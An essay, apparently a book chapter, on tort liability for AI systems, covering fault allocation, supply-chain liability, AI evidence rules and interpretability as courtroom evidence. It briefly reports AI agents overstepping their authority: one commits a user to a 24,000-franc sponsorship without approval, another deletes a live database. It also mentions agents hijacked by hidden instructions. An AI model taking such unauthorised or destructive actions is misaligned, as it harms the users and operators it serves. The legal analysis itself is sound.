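Once the woman in the van example has proved her claim, the jury values her injury and divides responsibility for it by percentage. Suppose the jurors value her loss at $9 million. They assign 50 per cent of the fault to the developer, which released the van without a dusk speed limit, and 30 per cent to the deployer, which ignored an alert about a dirty camera. They assign the other 20 per cent to the woman, who crossed an unlit road without looking. The amount she receives depends on her state's rules and on whether both companies can pay.

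### How her own carelessness reduces the award

Under the older rule of contributory negligence, a plaintiff who was even slightly careless could recover nothing for negligence. A few states, including Maryland and Virginia, still follow it. Nearly all the others have replaced it with comparative fault, which reduces the award by the plaintiff's percentage:

$9 million × (1 − 0.20) = $7.2 million

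California makes this reduction however careless the plaintiff was, but most states add a cut-off. The Florida Senate's *Comparative fault* (2026) bars a plaintiff who was more than 50 per cent to blame from recovering damages, and the Texas Legislature's *Civil Practice and Remedies Code* sets the same limit. If the jury had put 55 per cent of the fault on the woman, she would receive $4.05 million in California but nothing in Florida or Texas.

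No formula determines each party's percentage of fault. Texas jurors assign a whole-number percentage to each person who contributed to the harm, whether through negligence or a defective product, so they may have to compare a moment's inattention with years of engineering decisions. The jury in *Benavides* assigned 33 per cent to Tesla and 67 per cent to the driver. An expert's finding that a defect was 76 per cent likely to have been necessary for a crash does not mean that 76 per cent of the fault lies with the defect, because the figure measures confidence about causation, not blame.

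### When the deployer cannot pay

Under joint and several liability, the woman can collect the whole $7.2 million from either company. A company that pays more than its share can then seek the excess from the other in a claim for contribution. Under several liability, each company owes only its own share, $4.5 million for the developer and $2.7 million for the deployer. If both companies are solvent, she receives the same total under either rule. If the deployer is bankrupt and uninsured, the developer bears the $2.7 million loss under joint and several liability, while she bears it under several liability.

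Florida uses several liability, including in product cases. So does Texas, except that a defendant more than 50 per cent responsible owes all the damages the plaintiff can recover. At 50 per cent, the van's developer owes $4.5 million. If the jury moved one percentage point of fault from the deployer to the developer, the developer would owe $7.2 million.

California divides the damages by type. Until 1986, as the state's supreme court explained in an opinion published on SCOCAL, every culpable defendant was jointly liable for everything, whatever its degree of fault. Voters then passed Proposition 51. Defendants remain jointly liable for economic damages, such as medical bills and lost wages, but under Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1431.2* each owes only its own percentage of non-economic damages, such as those for pain. Suppose $4 million of the woman's loss is economic and $5 million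 is not. The most she can collect from the developer is:

(0.80 × $4 million) + (0.50 × $5 million) = $5.7 million

| Rule | Both companies can pay | Deployer is insolvent |
|---|---|---|
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $0 |
| Joint and several liability | $7.2 million | $7.2 million |
| Several liability (Florida) | $7.2 million | $4.5 million |
| Joint only above 50 per cent (Texas) | $7.2 million | $4.5 million |
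| Joint for economic damages only (California) | $7.2 million | $5.7 million |

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the victim when someone else's carelessness also contributed to the harm, so the manufacturer bears the risk that the other party is insolvent. Courts may still reduce the manufacturer's liability if the victim was also at fault.

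The supporters of Proposition 51 complained that plaintiffs sued "deep pockets", meaning wealthy defendants and public bodies with little connection to an accident. The complaint is somewhat persuasive when a defendant bears 2 per cent of the fault, but less so against the van's developer, whose defect was a cause of the whole injury. A developer can also refuse to supply deployers who carry no insurance, whereas the woman could not choose who operated the van.

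Several liability also gives defendants a reason to blame people who are not in court. In Florida, a defendant can assign fault to someone the plaintiff has not sued if it proves that person's fault at trial. Texas lets a defendant designate an unidentified criminal as a responsible third party if the facts make a crime reasonably probable. This could matter for software agents, which attackers can hijack by hiding instructions in a message. If a jury put 60 per cent of the fault on an unknown attacker, the developer would owe at most 40 per cent of the damages, even if the alleged defect was a failure to filter out such instructions. But Florida's Supreme Court has refused to let a negligent business shift fault to a criminal it should have guarded against.

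### Liability along the supply chain

A real van might involve more companies. Suppose one company trains a general driving network, called the base model. A second fine-tunes it (trains it further) for delivery work and sells the finished van. A third supplies the cameras.

Strict liability in the United States generally applies to every business that sells or distributes a defective product, so the company selling the van is also liable for a defect in the base model. The deployer uses the van to provide a service, so the woman must normally prove that the deployer was negligent.

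Sellers can be liable for defects they did not cause. In *Moreno v. S.H. Kress & Co* (FindLaw), toy-gun caps exploded in a three-year-old's pocket and burned him badly. The distributor was bankrupt and nobody could identify the foreign manufacturer. A California appeals court held the shop liable for all the damages, because Proposition 51 limits only liability based on comparative fault and the shop's liability did not depend on fault. In *Wilgenbusch v. Metalclad Insulation LLC* (vLex), an insulation supplier that was 7 per cent at fault also had to pay for non-economic damages caused by the manufacturers whose products it had supplied. These decisions would help someone injured by a van whose AI base model came from a developer beyond the reach of American courts. Many other states protect innocent retailers by statute, though often with an exception when the manufacturer is insolvent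 or out of reach.

Minnesota reaches a similar result with a different rule. Under the Minnesota Legislature's rule for products, when one company in the chain of manufacture and distribution cannot pay, the other companies in the chain absorb its share instead of the victim. A company less at fault than the victim still pays only its own percentage, so a dealer with 5 per cent of the fault would owe nothing extra to the woman, who has 20 per cent. The state's supreme court has since restricted such reallocation in general, but Foley Mansfield's *Minnesota Supreme Court Confirms Reallocation of Damages* notes that the ruling did not alter the product rule. The rule would not help the woman if the deployer went bankrupt, because the deployer is outside the chain.

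The camera supplier is liable if its cameras were defective. It is not liable because the network misread good images, unless it took a substantial part in the integration, as Google allegedly did with Character.AI. The same rule applies to the base-model developer, which will argue that it supplied a sound component and that fine-tuning made it defective. Under Section 402A, a seller is liable only if the product reached the user without substantial change.

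Experts can test that argument by replaying the crash with both sets of weights. If the base network stops in time and the fine-tuned one does not, fine-tuning probably introduced the fault. If both hit her, the base developer probably supplied a defective component. The test won't work if the base network cannot work with the van's cameras. Even when fine-tuning is to blame, the base developer may still be liable, because many courts hold sellers responsible for changes they should have expected. A company that sells a model for fine-tuning expects buyers to change it, and may have had to warn them that retraining can remove safe behaviour.

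Fault is harder to assign when a model's weights are free to download. Strict liability covers businesses that distribute products commercially, and a giveaway can qualify if it promotes the company's other products. A university laboratory that posts its weights for other researchers has a much better defence. The EU Directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It also treats a company as the manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then markets it. Both systems therefore tend to place responsibility on the company that turns free weights into a commercial product. That seems right, since the original supplier usually cannot recall the weights or see how people use them.

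Plaintiffs can also accuse a supplier of helping another company do wrong. In the Character.AI case, Judge Conway rejected Google's argument that it could not be liable for aiding the app's maker (Brittain, 2025, *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide*). According to the Tech Justice Law Project, which sided with the plaintiff, the claim survived because she had alleged that Google gave significant assistance and actually knew of the harms. A supplier that only posts weights online will seldom know enough about a particular product for this claim to succeed.

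The companies may also have agreed in advance who will pay. In Texas, such agreements override the statutory rules on how defendants split the cost. The agreements do not bind the woman, who never signed them.

### Why the agent takes no share

The van's network was assigned no percentage of the fault, although its action caused the van to hit the woman. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) explains that the law treats AI as property, which cannot owe a duty or be a defendant. Likewise, someone bitten by a dog sues the dog's owner. Idaho and Utah have gone further and passed statutes that deny AI legal personhood.

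There is also a practical reason not to assign fault to the network, which has no money to pay its share. If a court using several liability let jurors give the network 40 per cent of the fault, the developer 25 and the deployer 15, the woman would collect $3.6 million from the companies but could not collect the $3.6 million assigned to the network.

Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025).

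Those committees were considering AB 316, a bill that became section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code and took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, the defendant may still raise any other affirmative defence and present evidence about causation, foreseeability, or the comparative fault of any other person or entity. The van's developer could therefore blame the deployer for the dirty camera or the woman for her inattention, but could not argue that the van caused the harm autonomously.

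The preserved defences respond to an objection from TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce. Both groups feared that courts would exclude any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. TechNet also warned that the bill risked creating strict liability. The bill's text does not create it, and the woman must still prove a defect or negligence.

AB 316 may change little in practice. The Senate committee knew of no defendant who had successfully used the defence it bars, and the California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) called the bill "largely preemptive". No court appears to have applied the law by December 2026. A dispute is likely when a developer avoids the word "autonomous" and argues that nobody could have foreseen what the network would do. The legislative analysis said the bill was meant to rule out this argument, but the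 final text expressly protects evidence about foreseeability. A court that follows the text will let the developer make the argument, and the plaintiff will have to answer it on its merits.

### Agency law as an alternative

Agency law would place the loss on the van's deployer. An employer must pay for harm that an employee negligently causes within the scope of the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If a court treated the van like an employed driver, the woman could recover from the deployer without proving that the van had a defect or that the deployer was careless. She would still need to show that the van drove worse than a careful driver would have.

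The doctrine does not apply directly to AI agents, because a legal agent must be a person. The American Law Institute's 2006 Restatement of agency law treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. A court or legislature would have to extend the doctrine by analogy.

The extension would suit commercial fleets, since the deployer profits from the van and can insure it. *Moreno* also describes an earlier California case in which a live-in housekeeper, practising her driving for work, hit a pedestrian. Her elderly employer had limited assets but still owed the full non-economic damages, because Proposition 51 does not limit an employer's liability for an employee. But a claim against the deployer is worth little if the deployer is bankrupt, so the woman would also want a product claim against the developer, just as someone hit by a truck with bad brakes might sue both the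 driver's employer and the truck's manufacturer.

Agency law fits consumers less well. Someone who asks an assistant to book a flight has no practical control over how it does so, and it would be harsh to hold that person liable for whatever the assistant does. Agency law normally avoids this problem by distinguishing employees from independent contractors, who choose their own methods and are usually liable for their own negligence. An AI agent resembles a contractor in choosing its methods, but it cannot pay damages.

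### Tracing responsibility through authorisation and control

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, tries to adapt these rules to software agents. The proposal draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of shared plans and uses the log of the agent's instructions, messages and actions as the main evidence. A court would examine the particular step that did the harm and ask four things:

- whether a person had set an overall goal
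- whether a logged chain of smaller goals and actions connected that goal to the harmful step
- whether the step was within the agent's permissions
- whether the step was high-risk, for instance irreversible or legally binding, and the agent took it without asking for confirmation

One of Yao's examples is Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao treats the sponsorship as an unauthorised means to an authorised goal. Like the client of an independent contractor, Heyneman would not be responsible unless he had controlled or knowingly approved the method. A company might be responsible if it let the agent make such commitments without a spending cap or a confirmation step.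 If Heyneman had knowingly given the agent general authority to sign contracts, his share of the fault would rise.

Yao treats an agent that abandons its assigned goal altogether like an employee on a "frolic", the legal term for a substantial departure from the job. The user is then no longer responsible, and the developer becomes strictly liable for a design that let the agent do this without checking with the user. If the company that controlled the log did not keep it properly, the court could draw conclusions against that company.

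The four questions are useful because jurors can answer them without understanding a neural network. But the analogy to employees does not justify making the developer pay. When a human employee goes on a frolic, the employee becomes solely responsible, and the school that trained the employee is not liable. Holding the developer liable is a policy choice that agency law does not require, though it is defensible because the developer can build in confirmation steps. Strict product liability would not normally cover Heyneman's loss either, because it was purely financial. The framework also adds little to the van case, since the van was making its assigned delivery when it hit the woman.

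### Harm from several interacting agents

Mukherjee and Chang discuss agents that create other agents. In their example, a user asks "CreatorBot" for a report on market trends, and it launches several "ScraperBots" that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the bots, the user's instruction was innocent, and the developer can say it supplied a general-purpose tool. Mukherjee and Chang call this an "accountability chasm".

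One proposal treats an AI system's observable behaviour as evidence about the people behind it. Goal-directedness stands in for intent, prediction for foresight, and safety features for the standard of care. A causal diagram then links the system to its developer, fine-tuner, deployer and user. Safety features are the most useful evidence because they show which precautions people chose to include or leave out. Goal-directedness is weaker evidence, since a network may pursue a goal that none of its makers wanted.

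The gap is also narrower for physical injuries than the copyright example suggests. Strict product liability does not require intent or knowledge. A court can also treat 50 sub-agents launched by one developer's product as parts of that product, so the number of agents matters much less than the number of companies.

Fault is harder to assign when agents from different companies work together. Suppose a hospital connects one developer's dosing agent to another's ordering agent. The first sends the number 5, meaning 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The second reads it as a total dose of 5 milligrams, and a 70-kilogram patient who needed 350 milligrams is badly injured. Each agent's action was a but-for cause of the injury, yet each may have followed its own documentation exactly. If neither agent was defective and neither developer helped to connect them, the rule for component suppliers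 protects both developers. The patient can then sue only the hospital, and only for negligence, because the hospital provides a service and is not a seller.

Her lawyers would therefore look for a defect in how the agents exchange information. The dosing agent could have sent the unit with the number, or the ordering agent could have rejected a dose without a unit, and either change would have cost very little. If the jury faults both designs, it can divide the fault among the two developers and the hospital, as in the van case.

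The older doctrine of concerted action, which Yao discusses, makes people jointly liable for carrying out a common plan or knowingly helping another's wrongdoing. It would rarely apply here, because the developers may never have heard of each other. On the open internet, the hospital's agents might also deal with an agent whose operator nobody can identify. In a state with several liability, the patient could not collect the share of damages for any fault the jury assigned to that operator.

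## What explanation a court needs and how it becomes evidence

An explanation of the van crash could mean four things. A record of behaviour shows that the van approached at 40 mph and began to brake hard 15 metres from the woman. A counterfactual explanation identifies a change that would have prevented her injury, such as a speed limit at dusk. A design history shows why the developer built and released the van as it did. Managers may have worried, for example, that a speed limit would slow deliveries. A mechanistic explanation traces how the network's weights turned the camera images into a late command to brake.

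Engineers and lawyers have long produced records, counterfactuals and design histories. A mechanistic explanation of a large network is far harder to produce, and the developer may not have one. The woman's chances therefore depend partly on whether any element of her claim requires such an explanation.

### What each element requires

*AI Opacity and Explainability in Tort Litigation* (Henry Fraser, Rhyle Simcock and Aaron Snoswell, 2022) argues that explanations in court should match the facts a claimant has to prove. Its starting example is a case about Trivago, a hotel-comparison site that advertised itself as a way to find cheap rooms. Experts studied the site's ranking algorithm, and the court found that booking sites' payments to Trivago often moved a more expensive offer to the top. The regulator did not have to explain every ranking, because its complaint was that the advertising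 misled people.

The same approach works for the van:

| Element | Question for the court | Useful explanation | Who usually holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Did a company distribute the system as a product? | Terms and method of sale | Developer, deployer |
| Manufacturing defect | Did this van depart from the intended design? | Comparison with the specifications | Developer, parts suppliers |
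| Design defect (consumer expectations) | Was the van less safe than people expect? | Record of behaviour, advertising | Deployer, developer, the public |
| Design defect (risk-utility) | Would another design have been safer at acceptable cost? | Counterfactual tests, design history | Developer, rival companies |
| Failure to warn | What should the developer have disclosed? | Design history | Developer |
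| But-for causation | Would she have escaped injury without the defect? | Counterfactual tests | Developer (weights), deployer (logs) |
| Proximate cause | Was this type of harm foreseeable? | Test results, earlier incidents | Developer, regulators |
| Comparative fault | What did each party do wrong? | Record of behaviour, maintenance records | Both companies, witnesses |

No element of a product liability claim in itself requires a mechanistic explanation. In *Benavides*, Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida considered whether the plaintiffs' engineer, Alan Moore, could testify, and decided that the likely reasons the car failed to brake were immaterial to that question. Moore criticised Tesla for designing a car that would not brake in conditions like those on Card Sound Road, and his criticism applied whichever reason was correct.

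A mechanistic explanation could still be valuable evidence, especially if the woman blames the training. Suppose her experts retrain the network several times with more dusk scenes, and some of the resulting networks would have hit her while others would not. Another expert then discovers that the original network recognised pedestrians mainly by their moving legs, which her bags hid. If the training recordings almost never showed people with hidden legs, the discovery would connect that gap in the data to her injury. She would still need evidence that better data would have made the network rely on something else.

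The network's internals may also matter when she wants to tell the jury about earlier accidents. Courts generally admit these as proof of a defect or of notice only if they were substantially similar to the plaintiff's. Suppose another van hit a man pushing a pram at noon three months earlier. The developer will say the two crashes had little in common. But if the pram hid the man's legs and the network failed for the same reason, the earlier crash is much better evidence that the developer should have known of the danger. Two crashes on the same road at dusk may look alike but have unrelated causes.

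### The comparison with human drivers

Courts judge human drivers without examining anyone's brain, and under Widen and Koopman's proposal they could judge the van in the same way.

The comparison is weaker for a design claim against the developer, whose position is closer to that of a company that trained a bad driver. Courts hear claims about negligent training, and jurors can draw on what they know about how people learn. But few people know how training a neural network on 5,000 more recordings of dusk would change its behavior.

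A human driver can also testify, as George McGee did in *Benavides*, and jurors can decide whether to believe the account. A language-model agent can produce an account of its actions too, but it is less useful as testimony than a person's because it is further output from the network, not a recording of the process that led to the act. An expert can, however, replay a stored network's decision as often as necessary, whereas nobody could repeat McGee's drive with a different car.

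Courts sometimes consider a driver's mental state when deciding fault. In *Breunig v. American Family Insurance* (1970), a Wisconsin woman hit a truck after becoming convinced that God was steering her car and that she could fly like Batman. A psychiatrist testified about her condition. The state's supreme court accepted that a sudden mental illness could excuse a driver who had no warning of it, but upheld the verdict against her insurer because the jury could find that she had some warning.

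The psychiatric evidence mattered in *Breunig* because it might have excused the driver. A developer facing a strict liability claim has no equivalent excuse, so proof that its network mistook the bags for a bush would explain the failure but not excuse it. In a negligence claim, the developer might use the same proof to argue that nobody could have foreseen such a mistake, so defendants may want mechanistic explanations as much as plaintiffs do.

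### Whether a system should have to explain itself

Much of the academic work on legal explanation concerns decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan or release a prisoner. In *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017), Finale Doshi-Velez, Mason Kortz and colleagues proposed that an explanation should answer at least one of three questions. What were the main factors in the decision? Would changing a particular factor have changed the outcome? Why did similar cases lead to different decisions, or different cases to the same one? They thought an explanation could do this without tracing every signal through a system, and suggested holding AI to roughly the standard of explanation the law applies to people.

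This is sensible, but their second question changes a fact about the situation, while the but-for test removes the defendant's wrong. An expert might show that the van would have stopped if the woman's bicycle had carried no bags. That identifies what confused the network, but she was entitled to carry bags. To prove causation, the expert must show that the van would have stopped if the developer had done what it should have.

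Ashley Deeks, a law professor, argued in *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that judges should develop the requirements for explanations case by case, as they have developed much of the common law. Different disputes need different explanations, and Deeks expected judges' demands to encourage researchers to invent suitable methods. This approach suits product liability claims, which raise a variety of questions. But judges can develop rules only in cases that reach them, and companies have settled several of the most informative ones, including those over Walter Huang's death and Character.AI.

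Explanations can also prevent injuries, and when they can, failing to provide one may itself be a breach of duty. *Explainable AI under Contract and Tort Law* (Hacker et al., 2020) argues that doctors and company managers might soon have to use explainable models to avoid liability. A doctor who can see which symptoms led to a recommendation is more likely to notice a mistake. The paper accepts that explainability can reduce accuracy and demonstrates the trade-off with a spam filter. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) applies a similar idea to software agents, proposing explanations that help users prevent or reverse an agent's mistakes.

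These arguments apply well to the hospital agent that could not open a patient's allergy record. If it had displayed that failure before recommending a drug, the doctor could have checked the record. The arguments apply poorly to the van, because nobody was on board to read an explanation and the van had perhaps a second to act.

Frank Ramos, a Miami defence lawyer writing for CLM, an association for insurance and litigation professionals, says plaintiffs are starting to make a more ambitious argument, that a system is defective simply because nobody can explain it. The alternative design might be an interpretable model, a log of the factors behind each decision, or a human override that operates when the system's confidence falls. Ramos thinks these plaintiffs need not prove that the particular decision was wrong.

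That overstates the theory's reach, because the plaintiff must still prove causation. A log would have recorded the van's approach without slowing it down, and an interpretable network might still have hit the woman, though people would have understood why. A low-confidence override is much more likely to satisfy the but-for test, because it could have slowed the van that evening. A log could satisfy the test indirectly if, for instance, it would have revealed 40 near misses at dusk and led the developer to fix the problem. Ramos's main reply for defendants is that a simple model is not a reasonable alternative to an opaque one if it misses a tumour that the opaque one finds.

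### Getting an expert's explanation admitted

Most of these explanations would reach the jury through expert witnesses. In federal courts, the judge decides whether an expert may testify under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The side calling the expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, uses reliable methods, and applies them reliably to the case.

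In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court suggested four factors for judging whether a method is reliable:

- whether anyone can test it, and has done so
- whether other experts have reviewed and published it
- its known or potential error rate
- whether specialists generally accept it

The list is flexible. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court extended the judge's role to testimony from engineers and other experts who are not scientists. That was also a product case. An expert inspected a tyre after a fatal failure and blamed a defect, and the Court held that the trial judge was entitled to exclude the opinion. Some states, including New York, still use an older test based mainly on general acceptance, so evidence from a new technique may be harder to admit there.

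Suppose the woman's expert wants to present replays of the crash. To establish the simulator's error rate, the expert runs it on 60 recorded encounters whose outcomes are known, and it predicts 57 correctly. The error rate is 3/60, or 5 per cent, although with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be as high as 14 per cent. The simulator may also be less accurate in conditions like those of her crash. If all three errors came from the eight recordings made at dusk, it was wrong in 37.5 per cent of the cases most like hers, and the developer would have a good argument for excluding the replays.

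An expert offering a mechanistic explanation would face a similar test. The expert should first show that the method gives correct answers for networks whose workings are already known, and then that it remains reliable for a network as large as the van's. A coloured map of which parts of an image affected the network is not enough if the expert cannot explain how it supports the conclusion.

In *Benavides*, Bloom admitted Moore's opinions about driver monitoring and braking because he had based them largely on the car's logs and video. She did not require them to meet laboratory standards. Tesla objected that nobody had shown that a one-week suspension would change drivers' behaviour. Bloom replied that this argument was hard to maintain when Tesla had since adopted such a suspension itself.

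Another judge might have been stricter about Moore's undocumented conversations with Tesla owners. In 2023, the federal judiciary amended Rule 702 because many courts had been leaving doubts about reliability to juries. Bloom left several such doubts to the jury, reasoning that cross-examination is the proper way to attack "shaky but admissible evidence". A similar approach would help plaintiffs who can show what a network did but cannot fully explain it.

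### Machine output without an expert

Rule 702 does not clearly apply if a party presents a computer's conclusion without calling an expert. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* gives the example of an AI diagnostic report offered in a malpractice case to prove that a doctor missed a diagnosis. A technician might introduce the report without knowing whether the software was reliable.

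The federal courts' Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. Its chair, Judge Jesse Furman, described the proposal in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2025). The rule would apply Rule 702's requirements to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert if those requirements would apply to a witness who gave the same conclusion. It would not cover "simple scientific instruments".

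The committee also drafted guidance on systems whose results nobody can explain. It says that in most cases the judge should find that the party has not shown the method to be reliable, unless the party shows how the system was trained and proves, for example through validation studies, that it has a low error rate. The draft attributes the problem to a machine that has "developed the ability to program itself", which is misleading, because the developer's own code adjusts the weights. But the exception for validated systems is sound. People trusted aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they could observe its effects.

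Rule 707 would govern evidence produced by machines, not liability for what machines do. Suppose the van's log places the woman on the pavement two seconds before the collision. If she offers this entry to prove that the network calculated her position wrongly, she only needs to show that the log is genuine. If the developer offers the entry to prove that she was on the pavement and stepped out suddenly, the developer is relying on the network's calculation much as it would rely on an expert's opinion, so Rule 707 would require it to prove that the calculation was reliable.

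The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal for public comment until February 2026, with the Justice Department dissenting. Some commenters thought no rule was needed yet, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said unexplained AI evidence was already appearing in criminal cases. In May 2026, the committee declined to move the rule forward, according to Furman's next *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026).

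The committee's revised draft applies to "artificial intelligence" rather than to all machines, and requires advance notice to the other side. It ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but allows other proof in exceptional circumstances. In the accompanying note, the committee tells judges to consider whether anyone has validated the system in similar conditions, whether independent evaluators can use it, what records it keeps or deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce its output. These would be useful questions about an expert's replay even without a new rule.

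The revised draft would need another round of public comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule was necessary, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* by Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), which represents companies and defence lawyers. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* has since described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. For now, Rule 702 governs experts who rely on AI, and judges must fit other AI output into rules written for different kinds of evidence.

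Law professor Jeffrey Bellin would use the hearsay rule instead. That rule generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them outside court, because the other side cannot cross-examine that person. In the abstract reproduced in Solum's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), Bellin points out that no rule clearly prevents a witness from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. Expanding the definition of hearsay to include AI statements would close this gap, and existing exceptions would let judges admit the reliable ones. Furman's committee thought the hearsay rule was probably unsuitable because nobody can cross-examine an AI system. Bellin's answer has some force, since courts usually exclude hearsay because the speaker cannot be cross-examined.

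Bellin's proposal could matter when people question an agent about its own mistakes. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database and then produced a message that it had "panicked". Jurors might treat such a message as a confession, although it does not show what caused the deletion. Under Bellin's approach, a plaintiff would need a hearsay exception to use it. The rules usually allow an employee's statements about their work as evidence against the employer, so a court would have to decide whether an agent's messages count as the company's own statements.

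### The crash data in *Benavides*

Most new cars contain an event data recorder, which saves speed, braking and other basic measurements from the seconds before a crash. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car-safety regulator, issued a rule in December 2024 that lengthens this period from 5 seconds to 20. Such a recorder would prove that the van braked late. The woman's lawyers would need records from the driving computer to find out what the network had detected. The manufacturer largely decides what that computer saves and where it sends the data.

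This became a serious problem in *Benavides*. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Tesla told the plaintiffs certain crash data did not exist, but an independent researcher recovered it. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that the car had sent a package of video and sensor data to Tesla's servers within minutes of the crash, then deleted its own copy. A hacker known as greentheonly found traces of the package in a copy of the car's Autopilot computer, and Tesla then located the data on its servers. Tesla said it had not realised it had the data and denied hiding it deliberately.

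In October 2025, two months after the verdict, Bloom sanctioned Tesla for violations that she called "willful" and "deliberate", Electrek reported.

Moore used the car's logs and an augmented video showing what the system had detected to support his opinion about the failure to brake. Without these records, he could have shown that the car hit the Tahoe but would have struggled to prove that its software had detected anything. The plaintiffs obtained this evidence without anyone examining the network's weights. They needed a copy of the computer's storage, someone who understood Tesla's file system, and enough money and persistence to keep looking after Tesla had told them there was nothing to find.

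### What to preserve

An American company must preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. A fatal crash clearly creates that expectation, but a software agent's mistake may go unnoticed for months, and routine deletion may have removed the logs by then. A plaintiff's lawyer should therefore write to the developer and the deployer as early as possible, naming the records they must keep.

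For a software agent, those records should include:

- the exact model version and its weights, including any later fine-tuning, because a provider may change the model behind an unchanged product name
- every prompt, including the deployer's standing instructions, the user's messages, and any documents or stored memories that the agent read
- every tool call, with its time, the information the agent sent and the reply it received
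- the settings, such as the temperature, random seed, permissions and safety filters
- the surrounding code, any written reasoning the model produced, and records of human approvals

If one of these records is missing, a replay may not show why the agent acted as it did. If the hospital keeps the agent's recommendation but not the error message from the allergy database, an expert cannot tell whether the agent ignored the error or never received one. The records are also likely to be in different places, with the hospital holding the database's replies and the model's provider holding the weights. A provider will usually object that its weights are trade secrets. The judge can then let the plaintiff's expert run the model on the provider's computers under a confidentiality order.

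The cost of storage is rarely a good excuse for not keeping an agent's records. If an agent takes 200 steps to complete a task and each step produces 20 kilobytes of records, each task needs 4 megabytes, and 10,000 tasks a day produce 40 gigabytes. At 2 cents per gigabyte per month, storing a full year's records costs about $292 a month. Privacy is a more serious objection because the logs may contain medical histories or intimate conversations. In 2025, a federal judge hearing *The New York Times*' copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that the order overrode its users' choices. Its duty to keep new conversations ended that September.

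Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a company loses electronic records that it should have kept and nobody can restore or replace them. The judge may order measures to repair the disadvantage to the other side, such as allowing evidence about the loss. But the judge may tell jurors to presume that the records were unfavourable only after finding that the company intended to deprive the other side of them, which is often difficult to prove. If the Tesla data had disappeared for good, the plaintiffs would have had to prove what Tesla intended without the file that revealed what was missing.

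The rule also does not punish a company for failing to create records, so a developer could reduce its exposure to sanctions by logging very little. Ramos instead advises defendants to log every decision with its inputs and the system's confidence, and to record why engineers chose an opaque model over a simpler one. These records will sometimes help the plaintiff, but a developer without them may be unable to show that its system worked properly. Jurors may also wonder why a company that collected millions of recordings to train its network kept none of the crash.

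## What current interpretability can supply

An expert who told a jury that the van's network recognised pedestrians by their moving legs would need a reliable way to establish that. Interpretability researchers have several methods that might work, but they have mostly tested them on image classifiers and language models. They have also usually studied how a network works in general, whereas a court needs to know why a particular network made a particular decision. A judge applying Rule 702 would ask how often a method is wrong, whether a second run gives the same result and whether other experts would agree. The woman's lawyers would also ask whether their expert needs access to the network's weights.

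### Maps of what affected the output

An input-attribution map colours the parts of an image that most affected a network's output. In the simplest version, a computer calculates how much the output y would change if each pixel x became slightly brighter:

M = | ∂y / ∂x |

If y is the van's braking command, the map is brightest where small changes to the image would have altered the braking most. A map that was bright over the bags and dark over the woman would suggest that the bags had caused the network's error.

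Such a map is weak evidence, though jurors would find it easy to follow. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after an experiment in which a standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social judgement in a dead fish, reviews similar failures in AI research. Attribution maps can look just as plausible after researchers replace a network's weights with random numbers. Such a network has not learned to recognise pedestrians, but its map may still trace the woman's outline because pixel values change sharply there. Minor changes to an image can also alter the map greatly, and someone can doctor an image to change the map without changing the output.

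A more reliable approach is to cover the bags in the recorded images and run the network again. If the van then brakes earlier, the bags affected the braking, at least in those images. The expert only needs to run the network, so the developer could keep the weights on its own computers. The developer might object that the network was also not trained on images of a grey rectangle beside a bicycle, so the expert should try several ways of removing the bags.

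### Probes and learned features

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations, the numbers its neurons produce as it runs. The woman's expert could collect thousands of scenes, record the activations for each, and train a probe to predict from them whether a pedestrian was present. If the probe detected a pedestrian in the activations from two seconds before the crash, the network had information about her and still did not brake.

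However, a system can contain information that doesn't affect its behavior. Tesla argued in *Benavides* that its car's detections came from a "shadow mode" with no connection to the brakes, and a developer could make a similar argument about signals inside a single network. To answer it, the expert would have to change the signal and see whether the braking changed.

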